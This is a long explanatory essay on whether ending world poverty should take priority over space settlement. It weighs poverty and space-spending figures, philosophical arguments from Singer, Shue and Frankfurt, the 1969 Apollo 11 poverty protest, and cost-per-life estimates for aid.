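# Should ending poverty or expanding into space come first?

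## What exactly is being compared?

Whether to end poverty on Earth before settling space is a question about the priorities of a whole civilisation. The argument goes back at least to the 1960s, when the United States was paying for the Apollo Moon landings while many of its citizens lacked decent food and housing. Today some people think ending poverty should come first, some think both efforts should go on together, and some think expansion is urgent. Others would first reduce the risk of a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover.

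People in this dispute often talk past one another, because "poverty", "space" and above all "first" each cover several things.

### Poverty reduction

Poverty is usually measured by income. The World Bank (2026) defines extreme poverty as living on less than $3.00 per person per day. The line is set in 2021 dollars at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for price differences, so $3.00 buys roughly the same goods in Malawi as in the United States. In June 2025 the Bank raised the line from $2.15, which added 125 million people to the count, according to bne IntelliNews' *Extreme poverty falling steadily* (2025). Earlier figures therefore describe a smaller group.

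About 811 million people, one in ten, live in extreme poverty in 2026, down from around 2.3 billion in 1990. The World Bank's *Poverty* page credits most of the fall to broad economic growth in East and South Asia. That progress has nearly stopped. The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) finds that the rate is the same as in 2019, and projects that without faster growth per person, more people will be in extreme poverty in 2030 than now. By then, 87% of them will live in Sub-Saharan Africa, in places with conflict or weak government, or in places that fit both descriptions. Many people above the extreme poverty line still have little, and 3.7 billion people live on less than $8.30 a day.

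Child survival is a separate part of the comparison, since vaccines and bed nets can cut deaths even in a country whose incomes barely grow. According to WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026), an estimated 4.9 million children died before age five in 2024, including 2.3 million newborns, and proven, low-cost care could have prevented most of these deaths. Yearly deaths have more than halved since 2000, but the decline has slowed by more than 60% since 2015.

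Schooling, together with health, income and freedom, makes up human capability, meaning whatever lets people do what they value, including skilled work and research. The World Bank's economists note that nearly all poor households have only one productive asset, their own capacity to work, so a child's health and schooling largely determine what that child can later earn.

### Expansion into space

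Expansion into space means the whole long process by which people come to live and work beyond Earth, as far away as other stars. Its three stages differ enormously in difficulty.

People already use Earth orbit every day. According to the European Space Agency (ESA, 2026), the market for satellite services was worth about €490 billion in 2025, and satellite navigation made up 77% of it. But the only people living in orbit are the small crews of the space stations.

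Settlements elsewhere in the solar system, most likely on the Moon or Mars, would come next. A space settlement is a permanent community beyond Earth, so a research base with rotating crews, like those in Antarctica, is not one. A settlement is self-sustaining only if it would survive without supplies from Earth. That would be very hard, because its people would have to make their own medicines, electronics and spare parts for the machinery that keeps the air breathable.

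The last stage is settling other star systems. The nearest star beyond the Sun is a little over four light-years away, and Voyager 1, a probe now travelling at about 17 kilometres a second, would need more than 70,000 years to cover that distance. No existing vehicle could take people there. Some of the largest claims about the potential value of expansion depend on this stage, while most of today's money goes into the first.

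### The sums involved

The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, put its donors' foreign aid at $174.3 billion in 2025, or 0.26% of their combined national income. That was 23.1% less than in 2024 after inflation, the largest yearly drop on record. Germany, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States accounted for 93% of the fall, according to a later OECD brief (2026). Aid also pays for many things other than helping the very poorest, such as hosting refugees in donor countries.

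Ending extreme poverty would cost about 0.08% of world output if governments knew every household's income and could top each one up exactly to the poverty line. In practice, officials see only rough signs of poverty, such as what a house is made of. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost under this limitation. It uses household surveys from 23 countries that hold half of the world's extremely poor people, and a statistical model that sets each household's payment from traits an official could check. Reducing the poverty rate to 1% in those countries would cost an estimated $170 billion a year, 5.5 times what the same result would cost with perfect information. Extending the estimate to the rest of the world brings the total to $318 billion a year, or 0.3% of world output.

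That world total uses the old $2.15 line. For the $3.00 line, Sahoo and colleagues give a cost only for the 23 countries, $268 billion, which is 1.6 times the earlier sum. If the same ratio held everywhere, the world total would be around $500 billion a year. The estimate covers only the cash. It leaves out the cost of running the scheme, which they expect to be modest, and the effect of such large flows of foreign money on exchange rates, which they think could matter. The payments would continue every year with no end date.

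On the space side, NASA, the American space agency, received $24.4 billion in regular funding for fiscal year 2026, plus about $4 billion from a separate 2025 law, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Its 2027 budget is still undecided. The White House asked for $18.8 billion, a Senate subcommittee proposed $24.9 billion and a House committee proposed $24.4 billion, according to *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027* (Smith, 2026), published in November.

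Governments worldwide spent €119 billion on space in 2025, by ESA's count. Novaspace's *Global Space Spending Reaches $137B, Marking a Defense‑Led Era* (2026) gives $137.4 billion. The two figures are close but not fully independent, because ESA draws partly on data from Novaspace, a consultancy. Defence received 54% of the money. Civil programmes of every kind, from weather satellites to Moon rockets, received the other $63.7 billion, so less than half of the total went to exploring other worlds.

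No government budget includes a price for a settlement on Mars. The best-known figures come from Elon Musk, the founder of the rocket company SpaceX, who wrote in 2017 that a self-sustaining city would need about a million people. He estimated that sending them by Apollo-style methods would cost about $10 billion per person, and he hoped to reduce that to about $200,000. At the lower price, transporting a million people would cost $200 billion, excluding the cost of building the city. That price assumes a 50,000-fold reduction, so the $200 billion is better read as a target than as an estimate.

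| Quantity | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| People below $3.00 a day, 2026 | 811 million | World Bank |
| Deaths before age five, 2024 | 4.9 million | WHO |
| Foreign aid, 2025 | $174.3 billion | OECD |
| Cutting extreme poverty to 1% worldwide, old $2.15 line | $318 billion a year | Sahoo and colleagues |
| The same in 23 countries, $3.00 line | $268 billion a year | Sahoo and colleagues |
| NASA, fiscal 2026 | $24.4 billion, plus about $4 billion | Congressional Research Service |
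| World government spending on space, 2025 | $137.4 billion (€119 billion by ESA's count) | Novaspace, ESA |
| A million fares to Mars at Musk's target price | $200 billion, once | Musk, 2017 |

### Where the plans stand

No space settlement exists in late 2026, and the nearest plans are for a base on the Moon. Under Artemis, its programme to return astronauts to the Moon, NASA (2026) intends to send four people to low Earth orbit in 2027 to test systems for later landings. CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026) reports that the agency wants to land a crew in 2028 and will choose between landers from SpaceX and its rival Blue Origin only after testing both. The White House is determined to land astronauts before China does, and Smith (2026), in *White House Requests Billions for NASA, Golden Dome in Next CR*, reported that in November it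 asked Congress for a further $2 billion for Artemis. China's official aim is a crewed landing before 2030. SpaceX depends on Starship, its giant reusable rocket. AP's *SpaceX's supersized Starship launches into orbit for the first time* (2026) reports that Starship first reached orbit on 28 September and delivered its satellites before the company ended the flight early for safety. Jones (2026), in *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old*, pointed out that it still has major capabilities to demonstrate before it can fly complete missions to the Moon or Mars. In February Musk shifted the company's focus from Mars to a city on the Moon, which he thought might take under ten years, compared with more than twenty for Mars. Kommersant's *Илон Маск надеется на посадку Starship на Марсе через пять-шесть лет* (2026) reports that he hopes for a first Mars landing, without a crew, in five to six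 years. His dates deserve caution, because in 2017 he was aiming to send people to Mars in 2024. Folk (2026), in *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna*, quotes him as expecting to take up to tens of thousands of people to a Moon base within ten years, a number he admitted was rather outrageous.

### Three meanings of "first"

Someone who says that poverty should come first may mean a rule, a sequence or a piece of advice about spending.

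Strict priority means that nothing goes to the second aim until the first is met. A parliament would be following this rule if it closed its space agency and refused to fund another until nobody in the world lived on less than $3.00 a day. The effect of the rule depends heavily on what counts as ending poverty. Sahoo and colleagues estimated the cost of reducing extreme poverty to 1%, which would still leave some 80 million people in it. If the World Bank's projection for 2030 is right, a parliament that adopted the rule today would be further from its goal in 2030 than it is now.

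Order in time is much looser. It means only that one goal is reached before the other, however the money is spent in the meantime. Suppose a minister expects extreme poverty to end by 2060 and the first self-sustaining settlement to appear around 2200, and thinks this is the right order. She can still pay for lunar research now, since a project that takes two centuries has to start now to finish around then.

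Another question is where the next dollar should go. A donor with $10,000 might be choosing between a charity that hands out malaria nets and a laboratory that studies how to grow food in sealed habitats. The relevant measure for her is marginal value, the good done by the next unit of money or effort, rather than the average. Nets may have saved many lives per dollar so far, but one more dollar for nets does little in a district where everyone already sleeps under one. The right answer can change as money moves, so a person may say every year for decades that the next dollar should go to the poor without ever supporting strict priority. How to divide the whole budget is a separate question.

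### Who is choosing

A government can fund both aims at once. The United States gave $29.0 billion in foreign aid in 2025, and NASA's fiscal 2026 funding is about $28.4 billion, including the extra $4 billion. Congress could move funds from either to the other, or to something else.

A private donor controls only a small share of total spending and has to take the rest as given, so she is mostly comparing uses of her next dollar. A firm spends its investors' money and has to answer to them. The claim that SpaceX should pay for clinics is about what owners owe to strangers, and it needs a different defence from the claim that Congress should.

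Philosophers often discuss humanity as though it were one agent with one budget. This is a useful way to ask which use of the world's resources would be best overall, but it misleads when someone treats the answer as an instruction to a particular government. Even if humanity as a whole ought to spend 1% of its income on expanding into space, it would not follow that Malawi should do the same.

### Opportunity cost, expected value and existential risk

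The arguments rely on a few technical ideas. The most familiar is opportunity cost, the value of the best other use of the same money, people or time. An engineer who spends a year on a Moon lander cannot spend that year on cheap water pumps. If pumps are the best other thing she could have made, the opportunity cost of her year is the value of those pumps. Much of the dispute over space budgets is about a separate question, whether the money and people would in fact have gone to that other use.

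Expected value is a way to compare gambles by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose one programme will certainly save 1,000 lives, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing a disaster that would kill 100 million people. The second will almost certainly achieve nothing, but its expected value is 10,000 lives, ten times that of the first. If the chance were 1 in a million, its expected value would be 100 lives, a tenth that of the first. For disasters without precedent, nobody can estimate such chances to within a factor of a hundred, so two people can accept the same formula and reach opposite conclusions.

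Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed a billion people would be among the worst events in history, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors recovered. How much worse extinction would be depends partly on whether it is a loss in itself that happy future people never exist, as the total view holds and the person-affecting view denies. A space settlement might serve as a refuge. To survive a disaster that ended civilisation on Earth, it would have to be self-sustaining, because otherwise it would last only as long as its stores and spare parts.

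## Why do many people say poverty must come first?

Most people who would put poverty first still see some value in space. In *Social Critics of Space Exploration* (2010), Gonzalo Munévar, a philosopher who defends space exploration, writes that the typical critic may well admire it, just as she may think opera is good without wanting to spend billions on it. She objects because exploring space uses money, materials and talent that hungry and sick people may have a stronger claim to.

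Many Americans seem to feel that poverty should come first, although 71% called space exploration necessary in a poll cited in *Space* (DaVia, 2021), an essay that argues for helping the poor first. *The nutshell kings* (Ćirković, 2022), an astronomer's defence of space settlement, cites a 2017 study by the historian Roger Launius, who concluded that the American public has never much wanted to pay for spaceflight. The poet Gil Scott-Heron expressed the complaint about spending on space in his famous "Whitey on the Moon" (1970), whose narrator cannot pay his doctor while white astronauts visit the Moon.

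Set out step by step, the argument looks like this:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are very bad.
2. People and governments in rich countries could prevent much of this with money and skilled work that they now use for other things.
3. The same money does far more good for poor people than for people who already live well.
4. Putting off the settlement of space would sacrifice nothing of comparable moral importance.
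5. Anyone who can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance ought to do so.
6. So rich countries ought to deal with poverty before they settle space.

The core of the argument for putting poverty first comes from Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). The *Study Guide* to the essay, part of an online textbook on utilitarianism, sets out a similar argument about consumer purchases instead of space. Singer's essay never mentions space, so the claim that postponing space settlement would sacrifice little is an addition to his argument.

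### The child in the pond

In November 1971, when Singer was writing, nine million refugees from East Bengal, now Bangladesh, were short of food and shelter. Keeping them alive for a year would cost £464 million. Britain had given £14.75 million, while it expected to lose £440 million on developing Concorde, the supersonic airliner. Singer took this to mean that the British government valued Concorde about thirty times as highly as the refugees' lives.

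In Peter Singer's best-known example, someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, even though she will get her clothes muddy. He argued that it makes no moral difference if the child is ten thousand miles away, or if many other people could help and do not.

Singer gave a strong and a moderate version of the principle. Under the moderate version, people must prevent very bad things when they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. A believer in space settlement can easily escape this duty by saying that settlement is morally significant. In a later postscript, Singer conceded to the philosopher John Arthur that the moderate version makes the duty too easy to avoid, because someone could think that even fashionable clothes matter morally without being obviously irrational.

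The strong version, which he thought correct, excuses people from helping only if they would lose something of *comparable* importance. A flag on the Moon is not comparable to a child's life. But he counted failing to promote a great good as a sacrifice too, so a person who thinks that settlement would save humanity from extinction can accept the strong version and still pay for rockets. DaVia responds by quoting the Roman poet Lucretius on the serenity of not existing and suggesting that people should probably get used to the prospect of extinction. Many who want to help the poor first would not want their case to depend on that. They would do better to argue that delaying settlement would do little harm, which is a large question in its own right.

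Singer's principle gives ending poverty very large weight, because few uses of money compare with saving a life. It does not give poverty strict priority, because it leaves open what else might compare.

He also saw that giving too much could hurt even the poor. A country that gave away 40% of its national product might shrink its economy so much that it gave less than if it had kept to 25%. He called the matter academic because Western societies at the time considered 1% acceptable. The OECD's donor countries now give about a quarter of 1%.

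Singer leaned towards utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. To persuade non-utilitarians as well, he quoted the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, who held that the poor have a natural right to whatever the rich have beyond their own needs.

### Subsistence as a basic right

Henry Shue developed a modern argument from rights in *Basic Rights* (1980). In his account, a right gives someone good grounds to demand that society guarantee her the actual enjoyment of something against standard threats. A basic right is one that people must enjoy before they can enjoy any other. Physical security is basic because the right to vote means little to someone a gang will beat for using it. Shue argued that subsistence, which includes adequate food, clothing and shelter, is basic for the same reason. A starving person cannot take much part in politics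 or defend herself in court. A post on the Oxford University Press blog extends the argument to preventable disease, remarking that there are "no functioning political rights for the prematurely dead".

Shue held that nobody enjoys any right unless she enjoys every basic one, including subsistence. Mark Wicclair objected that if a society guaranteed its citizens protection from torture but not food, the hungry would still seem to enjoy the right not to be tortured. Shue's defenders answer that rights need a social guarantee, and that a hungry person's rights are never secure. For example, an official who controls the only food in a village can make her sell her vote or drop a complaint. That answer works well for voting but less well for torture, since a strictly enforced ban on torture would protect the hungry too. Subsistence is probably necessary for enjoying most rights, which is a strong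 claim but weaker than Shue's.

If his claim holds, it gives ending poverty something much closer to strict priority than Singer's principle does. People do not usually think a government may let a family starve to pay for a telescope. Nobody has a basic right to a city on Mars, so subsistence comes first whenever the two conflict. This ranking applies only to conflicts, so a government that already pays its full share towards guaranteeing subsistence wrongs nobody by spending what is left on a lunar base.

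Governments can abuse the phrase "what is left" by spending on other things first. In 1979 a panel of the United Nations Association of the USA endorsed a right to basic needs "when resources are available". Shue asked whether this required anyone to make resources available, or whether the poor would get only what remained after business as usual. A finance minister who funds the space agency first and then has no money left for food aid has caused the shortage herself.

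Some defenders of economic rights don't argue that ending poverty must always come first. In *Poverty and rights*, Nickel defends rights to subsistence, basic health care and basic education, and argues that they are affordable and that severe poverty creates "high-priority duties" for many parties. Sahoo and colleagues estimated the cost of ending poverty at about 0.3% of world output a year under the old poverty line, which fits his view that these rights are affordable. A high-priority duty can still sometimes give way to another goal, which strict priority would never allow.

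### Having enough

In a 1987 essay on equality, the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that it matters morally that each person has enough, not that everyone has the same. If everyone had enough, he argued, it would not matter morally that some had more. Philosophers call this the doctrine of sufficiency and divide it into two claims. The positive claim is that it is important for everyone to have enough. The negative claim is that above that level, neither equality nor extra concern for the worse off matters morally.

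The negative claim supports letting billionaires spend their money on rockets, provided that everyone else already has enough. Until then, the positive claim counts against that spending. How strongly it does so depends on whether bringing people up to "enough" ranks ahead of every other goal, so that no amount of anything else can outweigh it, or is merely very important. The first reading gives ending poverty strict priority, while the second gives it a large weight that other goals could still outweigh. Frankfurt's slogan fits either reading.

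Frankfurt's standard for "enough" is higher than bare survival. In his account, a person has enough money when she is content with what she has or when it would be reasonable for her to be. Few people would say that of someone living on $3.10 a day, and many would not say it of someone on $8. On this reading, his view could delay space settlement for far longer than a campaign against extreme poverty would.

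### What a dollar does at different incomes

A formula makes it easier to judge the claim that money does more good for the poor. Economists use the word utility for a number that stands for how well off someone is. They often assume that it rises with the logarithm of income, u = ln(c), where c is a person's income for the year. Each doubling of income then adds the same amount of utility, whether it takes someone from $1,000 to $2,000 or from $50,000 to $100,000. Surveys roughly support this, since people's reported satisfaction with life tends to rise by similar amounts with each doubling of income.

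Someone exactly on the extreme poverty line lives on $1,095 a year. If utility is logarithmic, an extra $365 a year, or a dollar a day, raises her utility by ln(1,460 ÷ 1,095), or 0.288. The same $365 raises the utility of someone living on $50,000 by ln(50,365 ÷ 50,000), or 0.0073, so the poorer person's gain is about 40 times as large.

The number depends heavily on the formula. If utility rose with the square root of income, her gain would be only about 6 times his. With u = −1/c, which assumes that extra money loses its value faster, it would be nearly 1,600 times his. Anyone who believes that extra money matters less to the rich has to accept that the poor gain more from it, but not that they gain 40 times as much.

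Whatever the exact number, this argument only gives extra weight to helping poor people, so it can't show by itself that ending poverty must always come first. To do more good than giving cash to people on the poverty line, a space agency funded by taxpayers who earn $50,000 a year would have to do roughly 40 times as much good per dollar as those taxpayers would get from keeping the money. Most public projects wouldn't do that much good. A discovery that billions of people can use might, because one person's use of it doesn't leave less for anyone else.

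The $3.00-a-day line has no special role in this calculation. An extra $365 a year still does about 16 times as much good for someone on $8.30 a day as for someone on $50,000 a year, so there is still a reason to help that person, though a weaker one than for someone below the line. The formula therefore conflicts with any policy that counts only how many people are below a line. A government with $365 a year could raise one person from $2.00 a day to $3.00, or ten people from $2.90 to $3.00. Helping the ten lowers the official count of the poor by ten instead of one, but under logarithmic utility the one person on $2.00 gains more (0.41) than the ten combined (0.34).

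A formula for income also leaves out a lot, including the deaths of young children. The cheapest ways to prevent these deaths, like vaccines and bed nets, may do far more good per dollar than cash. Many people who put the poor first consider these deaths the strongest part of their case.

### Opera, pure science and rockets

If the case is sound, it applies to much more than space. One of Singer's examples in 1971 was the Sydney Opera House. Australia, which was generous by the standards of the day, had given the refugees less than a twelfth of what it was spending on the building. The money for a telescope that studies the early universe, or for research in pure mathematics, could also have gone to the poor.

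He accepted this. He expected that a society following even his moderate principle would cut so much trivial spending that the consumer economy would slow down and perhaps disappear, and he thought there were good reasons to welcome that. He also did not think an unwelcome conclusion counted against the argument for it. His position is consistent, so the example of opera does not refute it.

The opportunity cost argument for putting poverty first is a problem for anyone who wants to close NASA and keep the opera house, because it applies equally to every dollar. Ten million dollars spent on opera would have bought as many bed nets as ten million spent on a lunar lander. The obvious reason to single out space is that rockets are expensive and opera is fairly cheap. A smaller budget does less harm in total, which may be a reason to cut the biggest budgets first, but it does not make the spending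 any better.

DaVia objects to the cost of sending people to the Moon or Mars, but he would keep satellites because modern life would come to a standstill without them. This position is easier to defend than an objection to all space spending. He still needs to explain why his objection doesn't apply to opera houses, whose benefits to the world's poor are also hard to find.

Arthur held that people may give extra weight to their own interests and purposes simply because they are their own. Singer rejected this, arguing that moral judgement requires some impartiality and that the evil of people starving to death would override any such allowance. If Arthur is right, people who have given a fair amount may spend the rest on music or astronomy, and a country may do the same through its taxes. But the same reasoning permits spending on rockets. Someone who puts poverty first can condemn all of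 this spending or allow some of each kind, but it is hard to find a principle that forbids only the rockets.

Munévar thinks supporters of space exploration have to show that exploring is worthwhile in itself and that it does not come at the expense of something more worthwhile. Supporters of opera have to show the same about opera, though people rarely ask them to. In both cases, the second point depends partly on whether the money would otherwise have gone to the poor.

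### When would poverty be over?

Ćirković observes that most sceptics about space settlement ask only for a delay, and complains that they do not say how long. He accepts some delay, but calls the answer "until we solve all problems on Earth" nonsense, because there will always be some problems on Earth. He also dismisses waiting until the Sun swells into a red giant, billions of years from now. Between these extremes, he finds mostly vague phrases. The same complaint applies to DaVia's condition that people should learn to live sustainably on Earth before they set out for other planets, because DaVia gives no test for when they have learned.

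Ćirković compares delaying space settlement with delaying action on climate change. Some people argue that cutting emissions will be cheaper later, and that acting now takes from poorer people today to benefit richer people in the future. He thinks this is irresponsible because it assumes the future will be richer, when climate change itself threatens that prosperity. He thinks the case for delaying space settlement makes the same assumption, and says the parallel holds insofar as settlement lowers the risk of extinction and makes civilisation more robust.

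Even with that condition granted, delaying space settlement is only loosely comparable to delaying climate action. Carbon dioxide builds up in the air, so every year of delay makes the climate problem bigger. Settling Mars does not become harder while people wait, and Ćirković himself expects the direct cost to fall if no catastrophe intervenes. Someone who would put off climate action because her grandchildren will be rich need not spend the savings on anyone in need, while someone who puts the poor first wants to spend the money now on people who are poor now. If the choice is between a woman living on $3.00 a day and a future settler who will almost certainly be better off, it is fair to say that spending on Mars takes from the poor to give to the rich. The comparison better fits people who would wait for cheaper rockets and do nothing else in the meantime.

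His complaint about the missing date is stronger, but it applies only to a goal with no end. Ending extreme poverty and preventable child deaths has an end that can be measured. The World Bank publishes a poverty line and a count of the people below it. In 2015 the members of the United Nations agreed to end extreme poverty by 2030, and to aim for no more than 25 deaths before age five per 1,000 births in every country. They will miss the poverty target by a wide margin, but anyone can check whether they have met it. People will still have broken hearts and bad governments after that, but those who argue for a goal with an end don't have to wait for these problems to be solved.

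This answers the objection that the rule could never be satisfied, but somebody still has to choose the line, and choosing $8.30 a day over $3.00 would more than quadruple the number of people to help. The World Bank's line also tends to rise as low-income countries grow richer, because it is based on their national poverty lines. If ending poverty had strict priority, a revision like the one in 2025 could delay a Moon programme by years.

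A clear target for ending poverty also doesn't guarantee when it will be met. A war or a drought can push people back into poverty after a country has met the target. Supporters of the rule would have to say whether space agencies should then close again. Even with a clear target, they would also have to explain why the wait is worth what would be lost by delaying.

Poverty is hardest to end in places that money cannot reach, such as war zones. If expansion into space must wait until no one lives below the poverty line, a warlord who blocks food convoys can delay every lunar base for as long as he stays in power, and closing the space agencies would not help the people he is starving.

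## Does money spent on space come at the expense of the poor?

Americans were making this complaint years before anyone reached the Moon. In 1964 the sociologist Amitai Etzioni published *The Moon-Doggle*, which attacked the Apollo programme for, in his view, drawing money and scarce scientists away from more useful work. After the landing, the British historian Arnold Toynbee compared it to building the pyramids or the palace of Versailles, and called it rather scandalous while people went short of necessities. The narrator of Scott-Heron's "Whitey on the Moon" complains that taxes take his whole pay cheque, so he feels he is paying for the rocket himself. In 1969 David Eaton, a Unitarian minister, told an audience of space and electronics experts that the $23 billion spent on going to the Moon had stolen money that Black Americans needed for job retraining and schools.

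### The protest at Apollo 11

On 15 July 1969, the day before Apollo 11 launched, the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy led poor Black families and mule-drawn wagons to the edge of the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. Smithsonian Magazine's *While NASA Was Landing on the Moon* puts the crowd at up to 150, while History News Network's *Why Civil Rights Activists Protested the Moon Landing* puts it at 500. On one placard, protesters complained that an astronaut's food cost $12 a day when $8 would feed a child, a comparison that understated their case because food was among the cheapest things on board.

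NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, walked out to meet them. Abernathy told him that a fifth of Americans lacked adequate food, clothing, shelter and medical care. According to an official NASA history quoted by Face2Face Africa, Abernathy called space flight an "inhuman priority" and urged that its funds go to the poor. In other accounts he sounds less opposed to the flight. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution recalled that his colleague Hosea Williams said "We do not oppose the Moon shot". Roger Launius, the historian of public opinion on spaceflight and a former NASA employee, found Paine's memo of the meeting. He told Bartels, in *Hundreds Demonstrated Against Poverty at Apollo 11 Moon Launch*, that Abernathy believed a great nation should be able to both look after its poor and explore space. Abernathy asked for places at the launch for ten families, NASA's support for the campaign against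 poverty, and help from its engineers in tackling hunger. Paine agreed to all three requests.

Paine also said that if not pushing the launch button would solve poverty in the United States, "then we would not push that button". He added that NASA's technical feats were child's play compared with the problems Abernathy was working on. He hoped Abernathy would use the space programme to spur the country to tackle its other problems boldly. Launius thinks Paine's sympathy was genuine. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *Civil Rights Activists Protest Apollo 11* (2019), Launius also said the protesters' question was valid and that NASA has never answered it very well.

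The remark about the button was easy to make, because by that day the government had already spent most of Apollo's $25 billion, and cancelling the launch would have recovered almost none of it. Cancelling the programs planned to follow it would have freed far more. Two months later Paine recommended a plan for the years after Apollo that would have led to a crewed landing on Mars in the 1980s. White House budget officials replied, in the Bureau of the Budget's *Space Task Group Report* (1969), that its costs looked underestimated. President Nixon turned most of it down, and in 1972 approved only the space shuttle. NASA shrank, which gives us some evidence of what happens when a government spends less on space.

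### Three claims in one

The complaint that space takes money from the poor combines three claims:

1. Space programmes and help for the poor draw on the same pot of money.
2. If space programmes gave up their money, it would go to the poor.
3. The money would do more good there than it does in space.

Cutting NASA to help the poor works only if all three claims are true, but someone can argue that a country is spending its money badly without predicting where the money would go.

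### Is there one pot?

Taxes and borrowing pay for everything a government does, so space and anti-poverty programmes loosely share the same funds. But Congress sets a separate ceiling for each of twelve yearly spending bills, and the bill that funds NASA also funds the Justice Department and the National Science Foundation. Money cut from the Moon programme can most easily go to something else in that bill, such as the FBI or a ground-based telescope. Foreign aid is in a different bill. Food stamps and Medicaid, the health programme for poor Americans, pay out what their eligibility rules require, regardless of NASA's budget.

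For decades, until 2005, a single bill funded both NASA and the department that runs public housing, so a larger budget for the space station could mean less for rent subsidies. The protesters were then nearly right that space and the poor drew on the same pot of money, at least for housing.

Etzioni's worry that space programs draw scientists away from other work applies whatever the budget rules are. A country has a limited number of good engineers in any one year, and Apollo employed about 400,000 people at its peak. Higher pay attracts more people into engineering, but that takes years.

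### Where the money went after Apollo

NASA's share of federal spending peaked at about 4.4% in 1966. It fell to about 2.3% in 1969 and 1% in 1975, and is now below half of 1%.

Federal aid to the poor grew by far more between 1969 and 1975 than cuts to NASA could have paid for. Spending on food stamps rose from about $250 million to $4.6 billion, and the number of recipients went from about 3 million to 17 million. Congress also created a guaranteed income for poor people who were old, blind or disabled. NASA's yearly spending fell by only about $1 billion over those six years, less than a quarter of the growth in food stamps alone. Defence fell from about 45% of federal spending to 26% as the Vietnam War wound down, so if any part of the budget made room for aid to the poor, it was much more likely defence than the Moon programme.

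American foreign aid shrank alongside NASA's budget, from about 0.58% of national income in 1965 to 0.27% in 1975. The poverty rate at home also gives little support to the idea that space spending comes at the expense of the poor. By the official American measure, which uses a far higher poverty line than the World Bank's, poverty fell from 22% in 1959 to 12% in 1969, while the country was building its Moon rockets, and then hardly changed in the 1970s. The fall owed much more to economic growth, Social Security and the anti-poverty programmes of the 1960s than to Apollo, and these reduced poverty despite whatever Apollo cost.

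Even if Congress does hand over the money, total spending on local services may not rise much. The Space Review discusses a 1996 Senate speech by John Kerry, who wanted to cancel the space station. It argues that if the savings had gone to local policing, towns would probably have spent less of their own money on police. Grants for clinics or schools can have the same effect.

### The aid cuts of 2025

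Foreign aid fell by 23.1% in 2025, or roughly $50 billion. Government space spending rose from about $135 billion in 2024 to $137.4 billion in 2025, according to Novaspace. Even if that entire increase had been taken from aid, which is very unlikely, it would account for about a twentieth of the cut.

The White House closed the main US aid agency and has asked Congress to cut NASA's budget to $18.8 billion, about a quarter below its earlier level. Congress kept NASA's regular funding almost level and let aid fall by more than half. There is no sign that aid recipients would have gained if Congress had agreed to the NASA cuts.

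In February 2025 the British government said it would cut aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027 to pay for a bigger defence budget. Since more than half of the world's government space spending is military, a little of the money moved from aid may well go to satellites, which have nothing to do with settling space.

### What a billion dollars could do

Whether the money would do more good for the poor is a separate matter, and here the critics have strong numbers. GiveWell, an American group that looks for the most cost-effective charities, estimates what it costs to save a life through each of the four kinds of programme it recommends. In GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* the figures range from $3,500 for vitamin A supplements to $5,500 for malaria nets. Malaria medicine for young children and cash rewards for vaccination fall in between. At $5,000 per life:

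$1,000,000,000 ÷ $5,000 = 200,000 lives

At the two ends of GiveWell's range the answer is about 286,000 or 182,000.

A net costs only about $6, but saving a life with nets costs $5,500. GiveWell (2017), quoting Peter Singer, explains that most children who receive a net would have survived without one, and some nets go unused. The cost per life has to include all the nets that didn't save a child.

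The figure of 200,000 is rough, mainly because of scale. GiveWell's costs per life saved are averages for grants made between 2022 and 2024, and an extra billion dollars would have to go where the need is less concentrated or delivery is harder. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026) says that $303 million, or 71% of the money it directed, went outside its top programmes. That implies the top programmes received about $125 million in a year, and a billion dollars would be eight times that. Some of the billion would probably save lives at $10,000 or more each.

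The aid cuts support the opposite conclusion, because they left cheap, proven programmes without money. *Can Bill Gates Save A Life for Under $2,000?*, a post on an effective altruism forum, quotes Gates as saying in May 2025 that his foundation normally saved lives for $2,000 or $3,000 each and was now doing it for less, though he gave no calculation.

GiveWell warns against reading its estimates literally. Studies tend to take place where programmes run well, so GiveWell lowers their results by a rough guess, and it also guesses where data are poor. It is cautious partly because in 2011 it investigated a widely used published estimate for another health programme and found errors that made the figure wrong by a factor of about 100. An error that large in its own malaria figures seems unlikely after so many trials, but an error of a factor of two would not be surprising.

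The figure also counts only deaths prevented. It leaves out the weeks of illness spared to children who would have survived malaria, and any extra income that healthier children later earn. It leaves out the benefits of spending a billion dollars in space, too. So it gives the opportunity cost of a lunar lander without showing that the lander is worth less. A defender of the lander has to name a benefit comparable to 200,000 lives, such as knowledge, useful technology or a safer future for humanity.

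The jobs that space spending creates do little to lower its opportunity cost, though they are a common argument for it. HuffPost Canada, defending SpaceX's 2018 launch of a Tesla car, cites a 1992 estimate that the American space programme had created or saved 352,000 jobs. The money does stay on Earth, where it pays engineers and machinists. But money for clinics also pays wages, and the engineers would mostly have found other work.

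Paine's remark about child's play is a better answer, though it applies to less than he suggested. A government can land people on the Moon if it has enough money and competent staff, but ending poverty also takes decent government and peace, which are hard to buy. Taking a billion dollars from NASA would therefore make little difference to whether poverty ends. But child deaths can be prevented before poverty ends, so his remark is a weaker answer to critics who talk about malaria than it was in 1969, when the question was how to end hunger in the richest country on Earth.

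### "It's only half a percent"

Defenders of space agencies often reply that their budgets are tiny. The philosopher James Schwartz, who argued in *Our Moral Obligation to Support Space Exploration* (2011) that people have a duty to explore space, pointed out that NASA received about 0.5% of the federal budget. According to *The Moral Duty to Explore Space (2)* (2018), he was answering people who would rather spend the money on the environment, but space advocates make the same point about poverty. The Planetary Society's *Why space exploration is always worthwhile* reports that members of the public have guessed that NASA gets as much as a quarter of the budget.

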